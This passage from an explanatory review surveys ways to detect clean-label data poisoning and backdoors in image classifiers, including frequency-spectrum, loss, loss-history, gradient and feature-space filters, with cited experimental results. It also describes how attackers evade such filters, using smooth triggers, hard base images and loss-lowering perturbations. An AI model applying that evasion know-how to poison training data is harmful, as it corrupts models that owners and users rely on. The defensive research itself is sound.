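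A perturbation can leave a photo's overall statistics almost unchanged and still be large in one part of the spectrum. Suppose, as an invented example, that the highest frequencies hold 1% of a photo's variance and half of the perturbation's. If the photo's pixel standard deviation is 0.25, a perturbation at ε = 16 raises its total variance by at most about 6% but can roughly quadruple the variance in the highest frequencies. At ε = 8, the high-frequency variance can still rise by about 80%.

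Most of the evidence that this happens comes from adversarial examples, which are test images that an attacker perturbs to fool an already trained model. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) studied images altered by AutoAttack, a standard set of such attacks. The changes appeared at random locations in the pixels but left strong signals in specific places in the frequency spectrum. Simple classifiers, such as logistic regression, learned to recognise the altered images by their spectra. *FeatureLens* (2025) likewise starts from the observation that adversarial perturbations tend to amplify high frequencies. Its detector uses 51 numbers computed from each image, of which nine describe the frequency spectrum and most of the others describe edges and other local changes in brightness.

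Attackers make clean-label poisons, like adversarial examples, by optimising pixel changes through a neural network, so the poisons could plausibly leave a similar trace. A defender who suspects a particular attack could make poisons with it and train a detector on them. The method in *SAGE* needs only two confirmed poisons.

*Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared several detectors on three attacks, including gradient matching with ε = 16. One detector came from *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021), which found that many backdoor triggers leave strong high-frequency traces and reported an average detection rate of 98.5%. This detector is a classifier trained on the frequency patterns of synthetic images with artificial, trigger-like marks, and its training did not include gradient-matching poisons.

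| Attack and dataset | Poisons in the training set | True positive rate | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 93.6% | 10.2% | 0.98 |
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-100 | 125 | 78.4% | 1.8% | 0.91 |
| Smooth backdoor trigger, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 3.2% | 0.4% | 0.32 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poison gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean image, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AUROC of 0.98 on gradient matching means that these poisons look quite abnormal in the frequency spectrum, even though their distance to the class average would hardly change. But the filter's precision of 10.2% implies that it also removed about 4,100 clean images, or 8% of them, to catch 468 poisons. On CIFAR-100, it removed more than 5,000 clean images to catch 98 poisons.

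Li and colleagues used ε = 16 in these tests. At ε = 8, the perturbation could have only a quarter of the variance, so detection would probably be worse, though by how much is unclear. There doesn't seem to be a comparable test on feature collision. Its bounded version probably leaves similar traces, because the attacker also optimises the pixels through a network. An overlay might be harder to detect this way, since it adds part of another photograph, and photographs vary mostly at low frequencies.

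### How a frequency filter fails

The last row of the table covers the smooth trigger, a backdoor pattern designed to leave no high-frequency trace. The AUROC of 0.32 means that the detector generally scored these poisons as less suspicious than clean images. It flagged 3.2% of the poisons and roughly 8% of the clean images. The 2021 paper that introduced the detector had already shown that such triggers could be effective.

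*ECLIPSE* (2024) examined eight clean-label attacks that try to lower a model's overall accuracy using bounded perturbations that are hard to see. Some of the perturbations were high-frequency and others low-frequency. Converting images to greyscale, an existing defence, worked only against the low-frequency ones. A filter that looks for unusual fine texture would miss those.

An attacker who expected a frequency filter could try to restrict gradient matching to smooth patterns. This would leave fewer ways to change each image, so the attack might succeed less often. Whether it would still work well enough needs to be tested, since the good result on gradient matching at ε = 16 comes from an attack that did not try to avoid the filter.

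The frequency detector also needs some images that the defender knows to be clean. Zeng and colleagues tested it with 100 such images from CIFAR-10 against a backdoor attack that puts a visible patch on each poison. It caught 99.95% of the poisons, but only 3.11% when they replaced one of the 100 clean images with a poison.

A defender who picks 100 trusted images at random from a dataset that is 1% poisoned has a 63% chance of getting at least one poison. If 0.1% of the dataset is poisoned, the chance is about 10%. Asking people to check the 100 images would help little if they miss clean-label poisons as often as the inspectors missed image-only backdoors. The drop from 99.95% to 3.11% involved a patch trigger, though, and a single gradient-matching poison among the trusted images might do less damage.

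## What shows in the loss

A loss filter uses a reference model's loss on each training image as the score and removes the images with the highest losses.

An image classifier gives every class a probability, and these add up to one. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives the image's label. The loss is 0 when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. A model that guesses evenly among ten classes gives every label a probability of 0.1, so its loss is 2.3 on every image.

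If an attacker adds the otter photo to the training set with the label "labrador", a reference model that hasn't learned the false label might give "labrador" a probability of 0.01, which makes the loss 4.6. The same model might give "labrador" a probability of 0.98 for a clean-label poison, since the poison is a slightly altered photo of a labrador, and the loss would then be 0.02. These probabilities are invented, but an ordinary labrador photo could easily have the same loss as the poison, so a loss filter that keeps the ordinary photo will also keep the poison.

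Loss filters catch many wrong labels. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) trained a three-billion-parameter language model on examples that included 100 mislabelled poisons, removed the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss, and trained the model again. The attack then caused misclassifications only 35.2% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary validation examples fell by 3.0%.

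### How images with almost no loss can change a model

If the model already fits a poison almost perfectly, the poison's loss is low and its gradient is close to zero, so training on that poison alone hardly changes the weights. But an attacker with a 1% budget on CIFAR-10 has 500 poisons, and their small gradients can add up.

The gradient is easiest to compute for the network's last layer. Let q be the list of probabilities the model gives to the classes, y a list with 1 at the image's label and 0 everywhere else, and h the list of the image's features. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the last layer's weights contains each entry of the output error, q − y, multiplied by each entry of h. Its length is the length of the output error times the length of h.

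For the mislabelled otter, the model gives 0.99 to "otter" and 0.01 to "labrador". The output error is +0.99 for "otter" and −0.99 for "labrador", so its length is 1.40, just under the maximum of √2 (about 1.41). When the model gives a poison 0.98 for "labrador" and 0.02 for "otter", the length is 0.028.

Suppose the cosine between a poison's gradient and the otter's is 0.1 on average, so the two are about 84 degrees apart. In each pass through the data, the 500 poisons together push the last layer's weights in the otter's direction by 500 × 0.028 × 0.1, or about 1.4. This is as far towards the attacker's goal as the mislabelled otter photo would push them.

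Most of each poison's gradient is perpendicular to the attacker's direction. If these perpendicular parts are unrelated to each other, they mostly cancel, leaving a sum of length about 0.63, and the combined gradient is only 24 degrees from the otter's. The 500 poisons have more total loss than the otter (10.1 against 4.6), but no single poison has enough to stand out.

This illustration makes several simplifying assumptions:

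- It counts only the last layer, while gradient matching uses all of them.
- It gives every image features of the same length. A poison with longer features would push harder.
- It puts all of a poison's leftover probability on "otter". If the model spread the 0.02 evenly over nine other classes, the total would be 1.05 instead of 1.41.
- The cosine of 0.1 is an assumption, not a measurement.
- It holds the poisons' label probability at 0.98. If training raised it to 0.999, the total would fall to 0.07, so the objection becomes stronger as the model fits the poisons better.

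The clean images also change the weights. Geiping and colleagues found that late in normal training, the changes from clean images work against the attacker's goal, and the poisons have to outweigh them.

The gradient-matching objective doesn't keep a poison's loss low, and there is some reason to expect the attack to raise it. According to *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022), the perturbation that best matches the target's gradient "introduces a local region of high training loss" around the poison. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) argue in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* that the attack works well on a base image only if the loss surface has sharp regions within the perturbation bound, where the attacker can make the image's gradient match the target's. Where the surface is smooth, the attacker can only partly align the gradient.

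A successful poison may have a higher loss than its base image. But the filter compares it with every other image in the class, and some clean labrador photos are also hard to classify.

### The loss depends on the reference model

Feature collision shows how much the reference model matters. Suppose a poison has exactly the same features as the otter photo in a frozen network. The last layer uses only those features, so it must give both images the same probabilities. If a clean last layer gives the otter photo a "labrador" probability of 0.01, it gives the poison 0.01 as well, and the poison's loss is 4.6. A filter that uses this reference model would catch the poison as easily as an otter photo mislabelled "labrador".

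The attack succeeds because the poison's loss falls when the victim trains on it. Shafahi and colleagues measured a median confidence of 99.6% on their targets in transfer learning. A poison with features identical to those of a target classified at that confidence would have a loss of about 0.004. Real collisions are only approximate, so the poison's loss would differ somewhat from the target's. Still, a defender who uses the trained victim as the reference model can't expect a successful collision to have a high loss.

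The loss also falls when the victim trains every layer, because retraining moves the poison back among images of its own class. In experiments of this kind, Shafahi and colleagues saw the training loss level off in the last few epochs, after the network had adjusted to classify the poisons correctly.

Poisons that surround the target don't always fit this pattern. In the bullseye polytope tests described earlier, the victim models assigned 16% of the poisons a label other than their training label. For those poisons, the training label's probability must have been below 0.5, so the loss was above 0.69 even on the poisoned model.

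The choice of reference model matters for mislabelled data too. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* reports that its filter was highly sensitive to how long the model had been trained before the loss was computed. Every example had a high loss after too little training, while after too much the model had learned the false labels, so the poisons had a low loss as well.

An attacker can plan for a defender who uses a clean reference model. Zeng and colleagues took poisons from three attacks (mislabelled images, a visible patch backdoor and the clean-label backdoor Narcissus) and perturbed them further to minimise their loss on a model trained only on the clean data. The extra changes lowered the loss and weren't very visible.

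They didn't try this on feature collision, where it would conflict with the attack. A poison that exactly matches the otter's features in a frozen network has the same loss as the mislabelled otter, so the attacker can't lower one without lowering the other. Gradient matching doesn't have this conflict, at least in its objective, because cosine similarity ignores the gradient's length.

### Dropping the highest-loss images during training

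Yang and colleagues tested loss filtering against gradient matching on CIFAR-10. They first tried combinations of the 500 poisons to find the smallest subset that was enough for the attack to succeed, and called its members effective poisons. Only 8% of the poisons, about 40 images, were effective when the victim trained from scratch, compared with around 90% in transfer learning.

One proposed explanation for the difference between from-scratch training and transfer learning is that from-scratch attacks have to match the gradient of a whole network, which has very many dimensions, with only small pixel changes. Few base images allow this. In transfer learning, the attacker only needs to match the gradient of the last layer.

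They then dropped suspicious images during training, so the reference model was the victim itself, partly trained on the poisons. One filter dropped images with a loss above a threshold, set at 1 or 2. A loss of 1 means the model gives the label a probability of 37%, and a loss of 2 means 14%. Another filter dropped images on which the model's confidence was below 0.25 or 0.5. They ran both filters in from-scratch training and in transfer learning, and compared the share of effective poisons each one removed with the share of all training images it removed.

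Neither filter eliminated the effective poisons, and both removed more clean images than Yang and colleagues' own method, EPIC, which drops images whose gradients are isolated from the rest of their class. Yang and colleagues plotted the shares removed as curves without giving numbers, so it's hard to say how close the loss filter came. They also plotted the positions of the images in the network at several points in training. The effective poisons were sometimes among their own class, sometimes among the target's class and sometimes on the boundary between the two. The poisons near the boundary would presumably have a higher loss, but they didn't all stay there.

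This test is better than an ordinary true positive rate because it counts effective poisons. In from-scratch training, a filter could remove 460 of the 500 poisons and leave the attack intact if the 40 it missed were the effective ones.

Yang and colleagues compare several defences by how often the attack still succeeds, but they leave the loss and confidence filters out of that comparison. Some effective poisons survived these filters, but the experiment doesn't show how many attacks still succeeded.

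The result about clean images also depends on how many images EPIC removes, which Yang and colleagues describe as a small number. *SAGE*, which presents a competing method, reports that EPIC removed more than 19,000 images, or 38% of the training set, when defending CIFAR-10 against gradient matching. A loss filter that removes even more than that is of little use. If EPIC removed far fewer in Yang and colleagues' runs, the loss filter may have been less wasteful than it sounds.

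### Where poisons rank in their class

Zeng and colleagues avoided choosing a threshold by using rankings. They ran five tests on feature-collision poisons, each with a different criterion. One was the pixel-distance test described earlier, which counted the clean images among the 100 most typical dog photos.

They also ran all five on a class in which they had labelled 1,000 cat photos "dog". A random selection from that class would be 83.3% clean.

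| Criterion | Clean images selected, feature collision | Clean images selected, cats labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 90% | 83.3% |
| Distance to the class average in pixels | 90% | 92% |
| Distance to a typical dog reconstructed from the trained model | 72.7% | 93.3% |
| Position along the main direction of variation in feature space | 87.0% | 82.7% |
| Loss after five epochs (low loss counts as suspicious) | 92.4% | 69.0% |
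| Estimated influence on the training loss | 91.7% | 72.0% |

Models often learn backdoored images faster than clean ones, so the loss criterion in this table flags images with low loss early in training. The 100 images it ranks as most normal are those with the highest loss, which an ordinary loss filter would remove first. The test therefore directly measures how common poisons are among the highest-loss images.

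Feature-collision poisons made up 7.6 of the 100 dog photos with the highest loss, compared with 10 expected in a random selection. In three ten-class subsets of ImageNet, the figure was between 6 and 8. Gaps of this size could easily be chance, so they are only weak evidence that the poisons' loss is unusually low. But an ordinary loss filter would clearly have done no better than random removal.

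Mislabelled images were easier to find. Cats labelled as dogs made up 31 of the 100 images with the highest loss under that label, against 17 expected by chance. When Zeng and colleagues gave random wrong labels to 20% of the whole training set, those images made up about 90% of the high-loss selection.

Correctly labeled poisons can still have unusually high loss. In CIFAR-10, Narcissus poisons made up 18 of the 100 dog photos with the highest loss, nearly twice the 10 expected. The count was 8 or 9 on the ImageNet subsets, so the excess may not occur across datasets.

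The criterion based on a reconstructed dog did much worse than chance. Zeng and colleagues trained a model on the poisoned data and used it to generate a representative image for each class. Of the 100 dog photos closest to the one for dogs, 27 were poisons in the feature-collision test and all 100 were poisons in the Narcissus test. The model had probably learned the attacker's changes as features of dogs, which would make the poisons look more typical than real dogs. The feature-collision result was much closer to chance on ImageNet.

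### Computing the loss on a model that hasn't seen the image

Zeng and colleagues' own method, META-SIFT, also uses the loss, but it is designed to measure each image's loss on a model that has not learned from that image. They reason that a model trained only on clean data should have a high loss on poisons, whatever the attack. The defender doesn't know which data is clean, so the method searches for the split of the training set that gives a model trained on one part the highest possible loss on the other.

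Testing every split is impossible, so the method gives each image a weight between 0 and 1. It trains a classifier on the whole dataset for one epoch. In a second pass, a small network learns to turn each image's loss into a weight, and the classifier keeps training on the weighted images. The method repeats this several times from different random starts. It also applies random crops, rotations, flips and blurs to the images before scoring them, and averages the weights. It then selects the images with the highest weights in each class as clean.

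In every CIFAR-10 test, including feature collision, the 1,000 images that META-SIFT selected contained no poisons. If 10% of the dog photos were poisoned, a random 100 of them would contain no poisons less than once in 30,000 tries. In the three attacks mentioned above, META-SIFT's selection also contained no poisons when the attacker had perturbed them to lower their loss on a clean model.

This is good evidence that loss can separate feature-collision poisons from clean images if the reference model hasn't fitted the poisons. But META-SIFT only has to find the 100 cleanest images in each class, which is much easier than finding all the poisons. Zeng and colleagues say it can reliably select about 5% of a dataset, and that a model trained on so little data would perform poorly. They didn't test it on gradient matching.

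### Harder base images make stronger attacks

An attacker who wants more effect from fewer poisons has a reason to accept a higher loss on each one. In the last-layer illustration, a poison with a label probability of 0.5 has an output error 25 times as long as one with a probability of 0.98, so 20 such poisons would push as hard as 500 of the others. Each would have a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.02, which is more unusual but still under both loss thresholds that Yang and colleagues tried.

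In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen et al. (2024) found a similar effect in clean-label backdoor attacks. They ranked the images of one CIFAR-10 class by the length of their output error, a standard measure of how hard an image is to learn. They added a wave-pattern trigger to 10% of the class without changing the labels. The harder the images they chose, the more often the trigger worked. They attribute this to the model learning to rely on the trigger when it can't easily fit the image from its ordinary features.

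An attacker who supplies only one class can't compute the output error, because that takes a model trained on all the classes. Nguyen and colleagues instead used a public pretrained network to score each image by its average distance in feature space to its 50 nearest neighbours in the class. The attacker poisons the images with the highest scores. On one class, the correlation between this score and the output error was 0.5. The table gives the share of triggered test images that a ResNet-18 classified as the attacker wanted.

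| Trigger, added to 10% of one CIFAR-10 class | Random base images | Base images with the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wave pattern | 60.5% | 85.4% |
| Small patch | 45.0% | 92.1% |
| Second image blended in | 37.6% | 60.9% |

The gains were smaller on a dataset of traffic signs, where the success rate for the wave pattern rose from 48.1% to 56.1%.

The images that made these attacks strongest were already outliers before the attacker changed them. The selection score is an outlier score, much like the nearest-neighbour distance in the filters that Paudice and colleagues tested. A defender with a similar pretrained network could therefore compute it too. A filter that removed the most isolated images in each class would probably remove many of these poisons, along with many unusual clean photos.

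Nguyen and colleagues tested their attack against three backdoor defences, none of which removes training images according to their loss. How easily a loss filter would catch the poisons also depends on the reference model. Hard base images probably have a high loss on a clean model, but a model trained on the poisons can use the trigger to fit them easily, which could bring their loss down quickly.

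Yang and colleagues describe the gradient matching attacker as choosing base images at random, and they suggest studying whether better choices could get around EPIC. Harder labrador images might strengthen that attack as well, but so far the evidence comes from backdoor attacks.

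## What shows over the course of training

A loss filter measures each image's loss once, using one reference model. A defender who records the loss after every epoch can also see how it changes during training. A poison could end with an ordinary loss but reach it unusually early, late or erratically. The training run as a whole might also differ from a clean one, for example in its accuracy or gradients.

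### How a network absorbs a feature-collision poison

In transfer learning, only the last layer's weights change during training. Shafahi and colleagues trained that layer with and without the poison and measured a 23-degree angle between the two resulting sets of weights. For a classifier that only separates dogs from fish, the weights form a single vector perpendicular to the decision boundary, so the boundary turns by the same angle.

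The target's score moves with the poison's because the classifier scores an image by a weighted sum of its features. If the poison is within 3 units of the target in feature space, their scores differ by at most 3 times the length of the weight vector. The difference comes near that limit only if the line between the two images in feature space is almost parallel to the weight vector. So when training raises the "dog" score of a poisoned dog photo, the "dog" score of the nearby target, a fish photo, usually rises nearly as much.

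After 100 epochs, the training loss was below 0.00001. If that is an average over the 1,801 training images, the poison's own loss was at most 0.018, so the model gave its label a probability of at least 98%. The poison's loss was presumably higher early on, when the clean fish photos were pulling the boundary the other way. But the boundary turned mostly in the first epoch, when the last layer had only just started learning and many clean images probably had a high loss too.

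A 23-degree turn in the decision boundary is large, but the defender would need a model trained on the same data without the poison to measure it, and she doesn't have one. She would also need to know how far the boundary moves between two clean runs. It could move a fair amount, because the last layer has more weights than there are training images, so many boundaries fit the data perfectly, and each run starts from random weights.

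The result is different when the victim trains every layer. Shafahi and colleagues took a small network already trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, added poisons to the training data and trained all its layers for ten more epochs at a low learning rate. The decision boundary turned by only fractions of a degree.

Poison Frogs tracks a single poison by projecting the network's features onto a plane that separates frogs from airplanes. Before retraining, the poisoned frog lay on top of the target airplane. Afterwards, the frog was back among the frogs, while the airplane was still among the airplanes. The paper explains that the attack exploits flaws in the early layers, which let a slightly altered frog pass for an airplane, and that training on the frog with its correct label fixes those flaws. It compares this to adversarial training, which makes a network more robust by training it on perturbed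 images with the right labels. With 50 overlaid poisons, the decision boundary again stayed still, but the target moved into the poisons' class.

At the start of retraining, a poison in this setting would have a high loss, because it is labelled "frog" but has the features of an airplane, but many ordinary new images would have a high loss too. The network's test accuracy was only 74.5%, so it would get about a quarter of them wrong. The poison might stand out among the old training images, all of which the network classified correctly, but it arrives as a new image. Its loss would then fall with the others over the next few epochs as the network learned them all.

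### What changes in a gradient-matching run

With gradient matching, the poisoned training run differs from a clean one. Geiping and colleagues measured the average cosine between the training gradient and the target's adversarial gradient, and after the first phase of training it stayed positive only in the poisoned network. Each batch contributes very little to this difference. With 500 poisons among 50,000 images and 128 images per batch, the average batch contains 1.28 poisons, and about 28% of batches contain none. Geiping and colleagues say the sign of the average matters more than its size, since a small push in the same direction at most steps adds up over 40 epochs.

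Each batch contributes very little to this difference. With 500 poisons among 50,000 images and 128 images per batch, the average batch contains 1.28 poisons, and about 28% of batches contain none. Geiping and colleagues say the sign of the average matters more than its size, because a small push in the same direction at most steps adds up over 40 epochs.

A defender can't compute this curve without knowing the target and the attacker's label. Trying all nine wrong labels for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would produce 90,000 curves. Some would look suspicious even without an attack, because a clean network with 92% accuracy gives a wrong label the highest probability on about 800 test images. The target may also be a photo taken after training, like the picture of the bag in the luggage example.

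The attack shows more directly in the target's loss and accuracy during training. Geiping and colleagues plot both for one example target, under its original label and under the attacker's, for a clean network and for the average of eight poisoned ones. Whenever the attack succeeds, the loss under the attacker's label must end up below the loss under the correct one, because the model now ranks the attacker's label first. They note that the model usually stops predicting the correct label before it settles on the attacker's. A defender tracking the target would see its prediction change, but she doesn't know which photo is the target.

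Validation accuracy gives almost no sign of poisoning. Geiping and colleagues compared poisoned and unpoisoned networks in seven versions of the attack on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy ranged from 92.13% to 92.27% for the unpoisoned networks and from 92.03% to 92.20% for the poisoned ones. The typical drop was about 0.1 percentage points, or ten images in a test set of 10,000, which is about as large as the differences among the unpoisoned averages. In one version, the poisoned networks did slightly better.

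### Which targets are easy to poison

The defender may not know the target, but she can ask which inputs an attacker would find easy. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* tests whether a photo's history in clean training predicts this. The measure is called ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). The researchers train many clean networks from different random starts and record, after every epoch, whether each one classifies the photo correctly. EPA is the share of correct predictions:

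EPA = (number of correct predictions) / (M × N)

where M is the number of networks and N the number of epochs. On CIFAR-10 they used 100 networks and 40 epochs, so each photo's score rests on 4,000 predictions. A photo that every network learns in the first epoch and never gets wrong again scores close to 1. One that the networks keep changing their minds about, or learn late, scores lower.

The researchers used gradient matching to attack three photos of cars, with varying results, trying all nine wrong labels for each photo and eight victim networks per label.

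| Car photo | EPA in clean training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Almost always classified correctly | 0.9988 | 22.22% |
| Often misclassified | 0.6775 | 90.28% |
| Almost never classified correctly | 0.0275 | 98.61% |

They then ran 72,000 attack trials on the 50 photos with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class. For planes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA photos and 93.83% of the time on the low-EPA ones. Some of this gap may come from photos that clean networks already get wrong. In 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs of photo and attacker's label, the clean model already predicted the attacker's label, so the attack would count as a success even if the poison had no effect. The researchers removed those pairs when they later compared attackers' labels.

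A smaller test avoids most of this problem and is more informative for a defender. It used photos of planes that the attacker wanted the model to classify as birds, and it included low-EPA photos only if the clean model's final confidence in the correct label was above 0.98.

| Planes attacked as "bird" | Average EPA | Final confidence in "plane" | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily classified | 0.9955 | 0.9985 | 0.468 |
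| Less steadily classified | 0.9249 | 0.9999 | 0.905 |

At the end of training, both groups looked safe and the more vulnerable group had the higher confidence, so only their training history distinguished them. Shafahi and colleagues found that targets with low final confidence were easier to attack, but they compared the 50 least confident airplanes with random ones, whereas here every photo had high confidence. The result covers one pair of classes, and attack success varied a lot within the groups, with a spread of 0.37 around the steady photos' average.

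EPA separates extremes much better than it ranks ordinary photos. For 200 planes picked at random, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was −0.144, so EPA accounted for only about 2% of the variation. For bullseye polytope, the correlation was −0.511, and EPA accounted for about 26%. The gap between high-EPA and low-EPA targets also depends on the poison budget. Dogs were easy targets at a 1% budget, with success rates of 0.963 for high EPA and 0.988 for low EPA, but at 0.1% the rates were 0.263 and 0.662.

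In transfer learning, the pattern also held for feature collision, even though the test included only photos that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training. The attack succeeded on 1.2% of the high-EPA targets and 28.4% of the low-EPA ones. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet. In one test there, gradient matching succeeded on 65.6% of the photos with the highest EPA, 84.4% of those in the middle and 25% of those with the lowest. The researchers attribute this to underfitting, since the dataset has only 500 training images per class and the networks' predictions were too noisy to be a useful history.

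EPA also doesn't show which wrong label would be easiest for an attacker to induce. To estimate that, the researchers measure the smallest single gradient step on the clean model's weights that makes the model give the photo the attacker's label. In eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, this step was larger for the hardest label than for the easiest one, but the differences were mostly smaller than the spread within each group, so step size is a rough guide at best.

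This helps a defender who already has the inputs she wants to protect. She can rank them before anyone attacks and check the vulnerable ones by hand, or compare several models' predictions on them. If she has no correct labels, she can use the share of predictions that went to the most common label, which gives a similar ranking. But the scores describe possible targets, so she can't use them to identify the poisons among the 50,000 training images.

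### The size and direction of the poisons' gradients

The poisons might show up in the gradients they contribute. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* that gradients are a better place to look than the final loss. A neural network has many sets of weights with similarly low loss. An attack on overall accuracy drives training towards weights with a higher loss, which a defender could notice. A targeted attack can lead to weights whose loss is about as low as a clean model's, so the final loss doesn't distinguish the two. The difference would be in the path training took to reach those weights.

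They illustrate this argument with a diagram rather than measurements, but it fits the feature collision results, in which the poisoned models reached almost zero training loss.

Hong and colleagues recorded the average gradient of the poisons and that of the clean examples in each epoch, then compared the two gradients' lengths and calculated the cosine between them. Most of this analysis used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They overlaid pictures of coats on 100 pictures of dresses, kept the label "dress" and varied the strength of the overlay.

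The poisons' gradients were longer than the clean ones, and the cosine between them was below zero, so the poisons were pulling the model away from what the clean images taught it. The length ratio was larger when retraining started from a network that had already learned the clean images, because those images produced small gradients. Both signals were clearest at full strength, when the picture is a coat wrongly labeled "dress". At 10% strength, when the overlay is faint and a person would still accept the picture as a dress, both fluctuated much more from epoch to epoch, so the evidence is weakest for these images.

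A separate experiment tested the feature-collision attack itself on records of customers' purchases. A logistic regression model was trained for 100 epochs on clean data, then retrained for 50 epochs with one poison added. In one successful attack, the poison's gradient was on average 7.46 times as long as the clean gradient.

That probably overstates how far the poison stood out, because Hong and colleagues appear to average the clean gradients before measuring their length. Averaging cancels the parts that point in opposite directions. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, but their average, (0.1, 0.3), has length 0.32. A single poison's gradient isn't shortened this way. A filter would have to compare the poison with individual clean records, and some unusual customers may also produce gradients several times the length of the average.

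Clipping, which shortens any gradient above a maximum length, could stop poisons that depend on long gradients. Hong and colleagues tried it with different limits. For attacks with one poison on the purchase records, a strict limit reduced the success rate from 46.58% to 9.33%. But when the attacker could add more poisons, clipping alone never brought the success rate below 94.67%. The attacker made up for the shorter gradients by using more poisons, 5.43 on average under the strictest limit compared with 1.08 under the loosest.

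Gradient matching, which came after Hong and colleagues' paper, has always used many poisons, and its objective ignores the length of their gradients, so there is less reason to expect long ones. Geiping and colleagues later tested a related defence, which clips gradients and adds random noise to them. Reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points. But they clipped the gradient of each batch as a whole, so their test doesn't show whether individual poisons had unusually long gradients.

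### Loss histories work against backdoors

*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) introduces BaDLoss, a detector that uses each image's whole loss history. Some earlier defences relied on models learning backdoored images faster than clean ones, and others relied on models learning them more slowly. Alex and colleagues plotted the average loss over 50 epochs for seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 and found both patterns. For every attack, the poisoned images' average curve differed from the clean images' curve.

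The defender starts with 250 images she knows are clean. She trains a model for 30 epochs on everything and saves every image's loss after each epoch, which gives a list of up to 30 numbers per image. The anomaly score is based on the average straight-line distance from an image's list to the lists of the 50 most similar clean images. She removes the 40% of training images with the highest scores and trains again from the start.

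The invented example below uses four epochs and one clean reference image.

| Image | Loss after each of four epochs | Distance to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Clean reference | 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 | 0 |
| Learned quickly | 0.5, 0.1, 0.0, 0.0 | 1.83 |
| Learned slowly | 2.3, 2.2, 2.0, 1.5 | 2.34 |
| Learned like a clean image | 2.0, 1.1, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.14 |

A filter that removes images with a high final loss would find only the slowly learned image. The distance from the reference also reveals the quickly learned image, whose final loss is lower than the reference's, but it can't reveal an image that the model learns at the normal pace.

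Alex and colleagues put all seven attacks into CIFAR-10 at once, which poisoned about 8% of the training images. After BaDLoss removed 40% of the images, the backdoors worked 7.98% of the time on average, compared with 64.48% for the other defences they tried. On a traffic-sign dataset, where they left out one attack, the figures were 10.29% and 84.28%.

All seven attacks depend on a trigger that the attacker also adds to the test image, and none of them is feature collision or gradient matching. Six change the labels of the poisons. The seventh is a clean-label attack that adds wavy stripes to images of one class. Its poisons also had a distinct average loss curve, so a correct label isn't enough to make an image's loss history look normal.

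Alex and colleagues' explanation for their results doesn't apply to an attack without a trigger. They argue that a backdoor must rely on a feature that ordinary images lack, because the attacker has to be able to add it to any image later. The model learns this unnatural feature at a different pace from natural ones, and the difference shows up in the loss curve. In the otter attack, the target is an unmodified photo, and gradient matching gives each labrador its own small perturbation, so the poisons don't need to share any pattern for the model to learn early or late.

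Neither Shafahi and colleagues nor Geiping and colleagues plot the loss of individual poisons from epoch to epoch, so whether a model learns these poisons unusually fast or slowly remains open. Two results described earlier offer only indirect evidence, because neither comes from following a single poison's loss through a whole run. Zeng and colleagues found no sign in their loss ranking after five epochs that models learn feature-collision poisons slowly. The scattered positions of Yang and colleagues' effective poisons could mean that the loss of those poisons is less steady.

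A test of BaDLoss on gradient matching would also need to compare it with removing images at random. With 500 poisons in CIFAR-10, BaDLoss would discard 20,000 images, at least 19,500 of them clean. Removing 20,000 at random would take out about 200 of the poisons, which might not be enough to stop the attack. On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues randomly removed half of the victim's training data, poisons included, and the attack still succeeded in all five runs. When they removed 70%, it succeeded in three of the five.

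## What shows in a network's feature space

Feature collision places images labelled "labrador" among the otters in feature space, where a defender can look for them. Gradient matching doesn't require the poisons to be in any particular region. Filters that score an image's position in feature space therefore work much better against feature collision than against gradient matching. Their success also depends on which network computes the features and how many poisons the attacker adds.

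### Three ways to score a position

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) compares three filters of this kind. In each, the defender first passes every training image through a reference model and records the penultimate-layer activations.

The centroid filter then averages the features of all images with the same label to get the class centroid. It measures each image's straight-line distance to that centroid and removes a fixed share of the class, starting with the farthest images.

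A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around each class. Its score for an image x is

s(x) = Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖²)

where the sum runs over the images xᵢ in the class, γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the fitting procedure chooses the weights αᵢ. Each exponential is close to 1 if x lies very near image i and close to 0 if it lies far away. An image therefore scores high if it has close neighbours in its own class, and the filter removes the images with the lowest scores. A setting called ν roughly limits the share of the class that can fall outside the boundary. Peri and colleagues set it to 0.01.

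For each image, Deep k-NN finds the k nearest training images from all classes in feature space and counts how often each label occurs among them. If the image's own label isn't the most common, the filter removes the image.

The invented example below uses a feature space with two dimensions, where the average labrador is at (0, 0) and the average otter is at (10, 0).

| Image, labelled "labrador" | Position | Distance to the labrador centroid | Most common label among its neighbours |
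|---|---|---|---|
| Typical photo | (1, 2) | 2.2 | Labrador |
| Unusual but clean photo | (−2, 9) | 9.2 | Labrador |
| Feature-collision poison | (8, 1) | 8.1 | Otter |

The centroid filter would remove the unusual clean photo before the poison. Deep k-NN would remove only the poison.

### Results on feature collision and convex polytope

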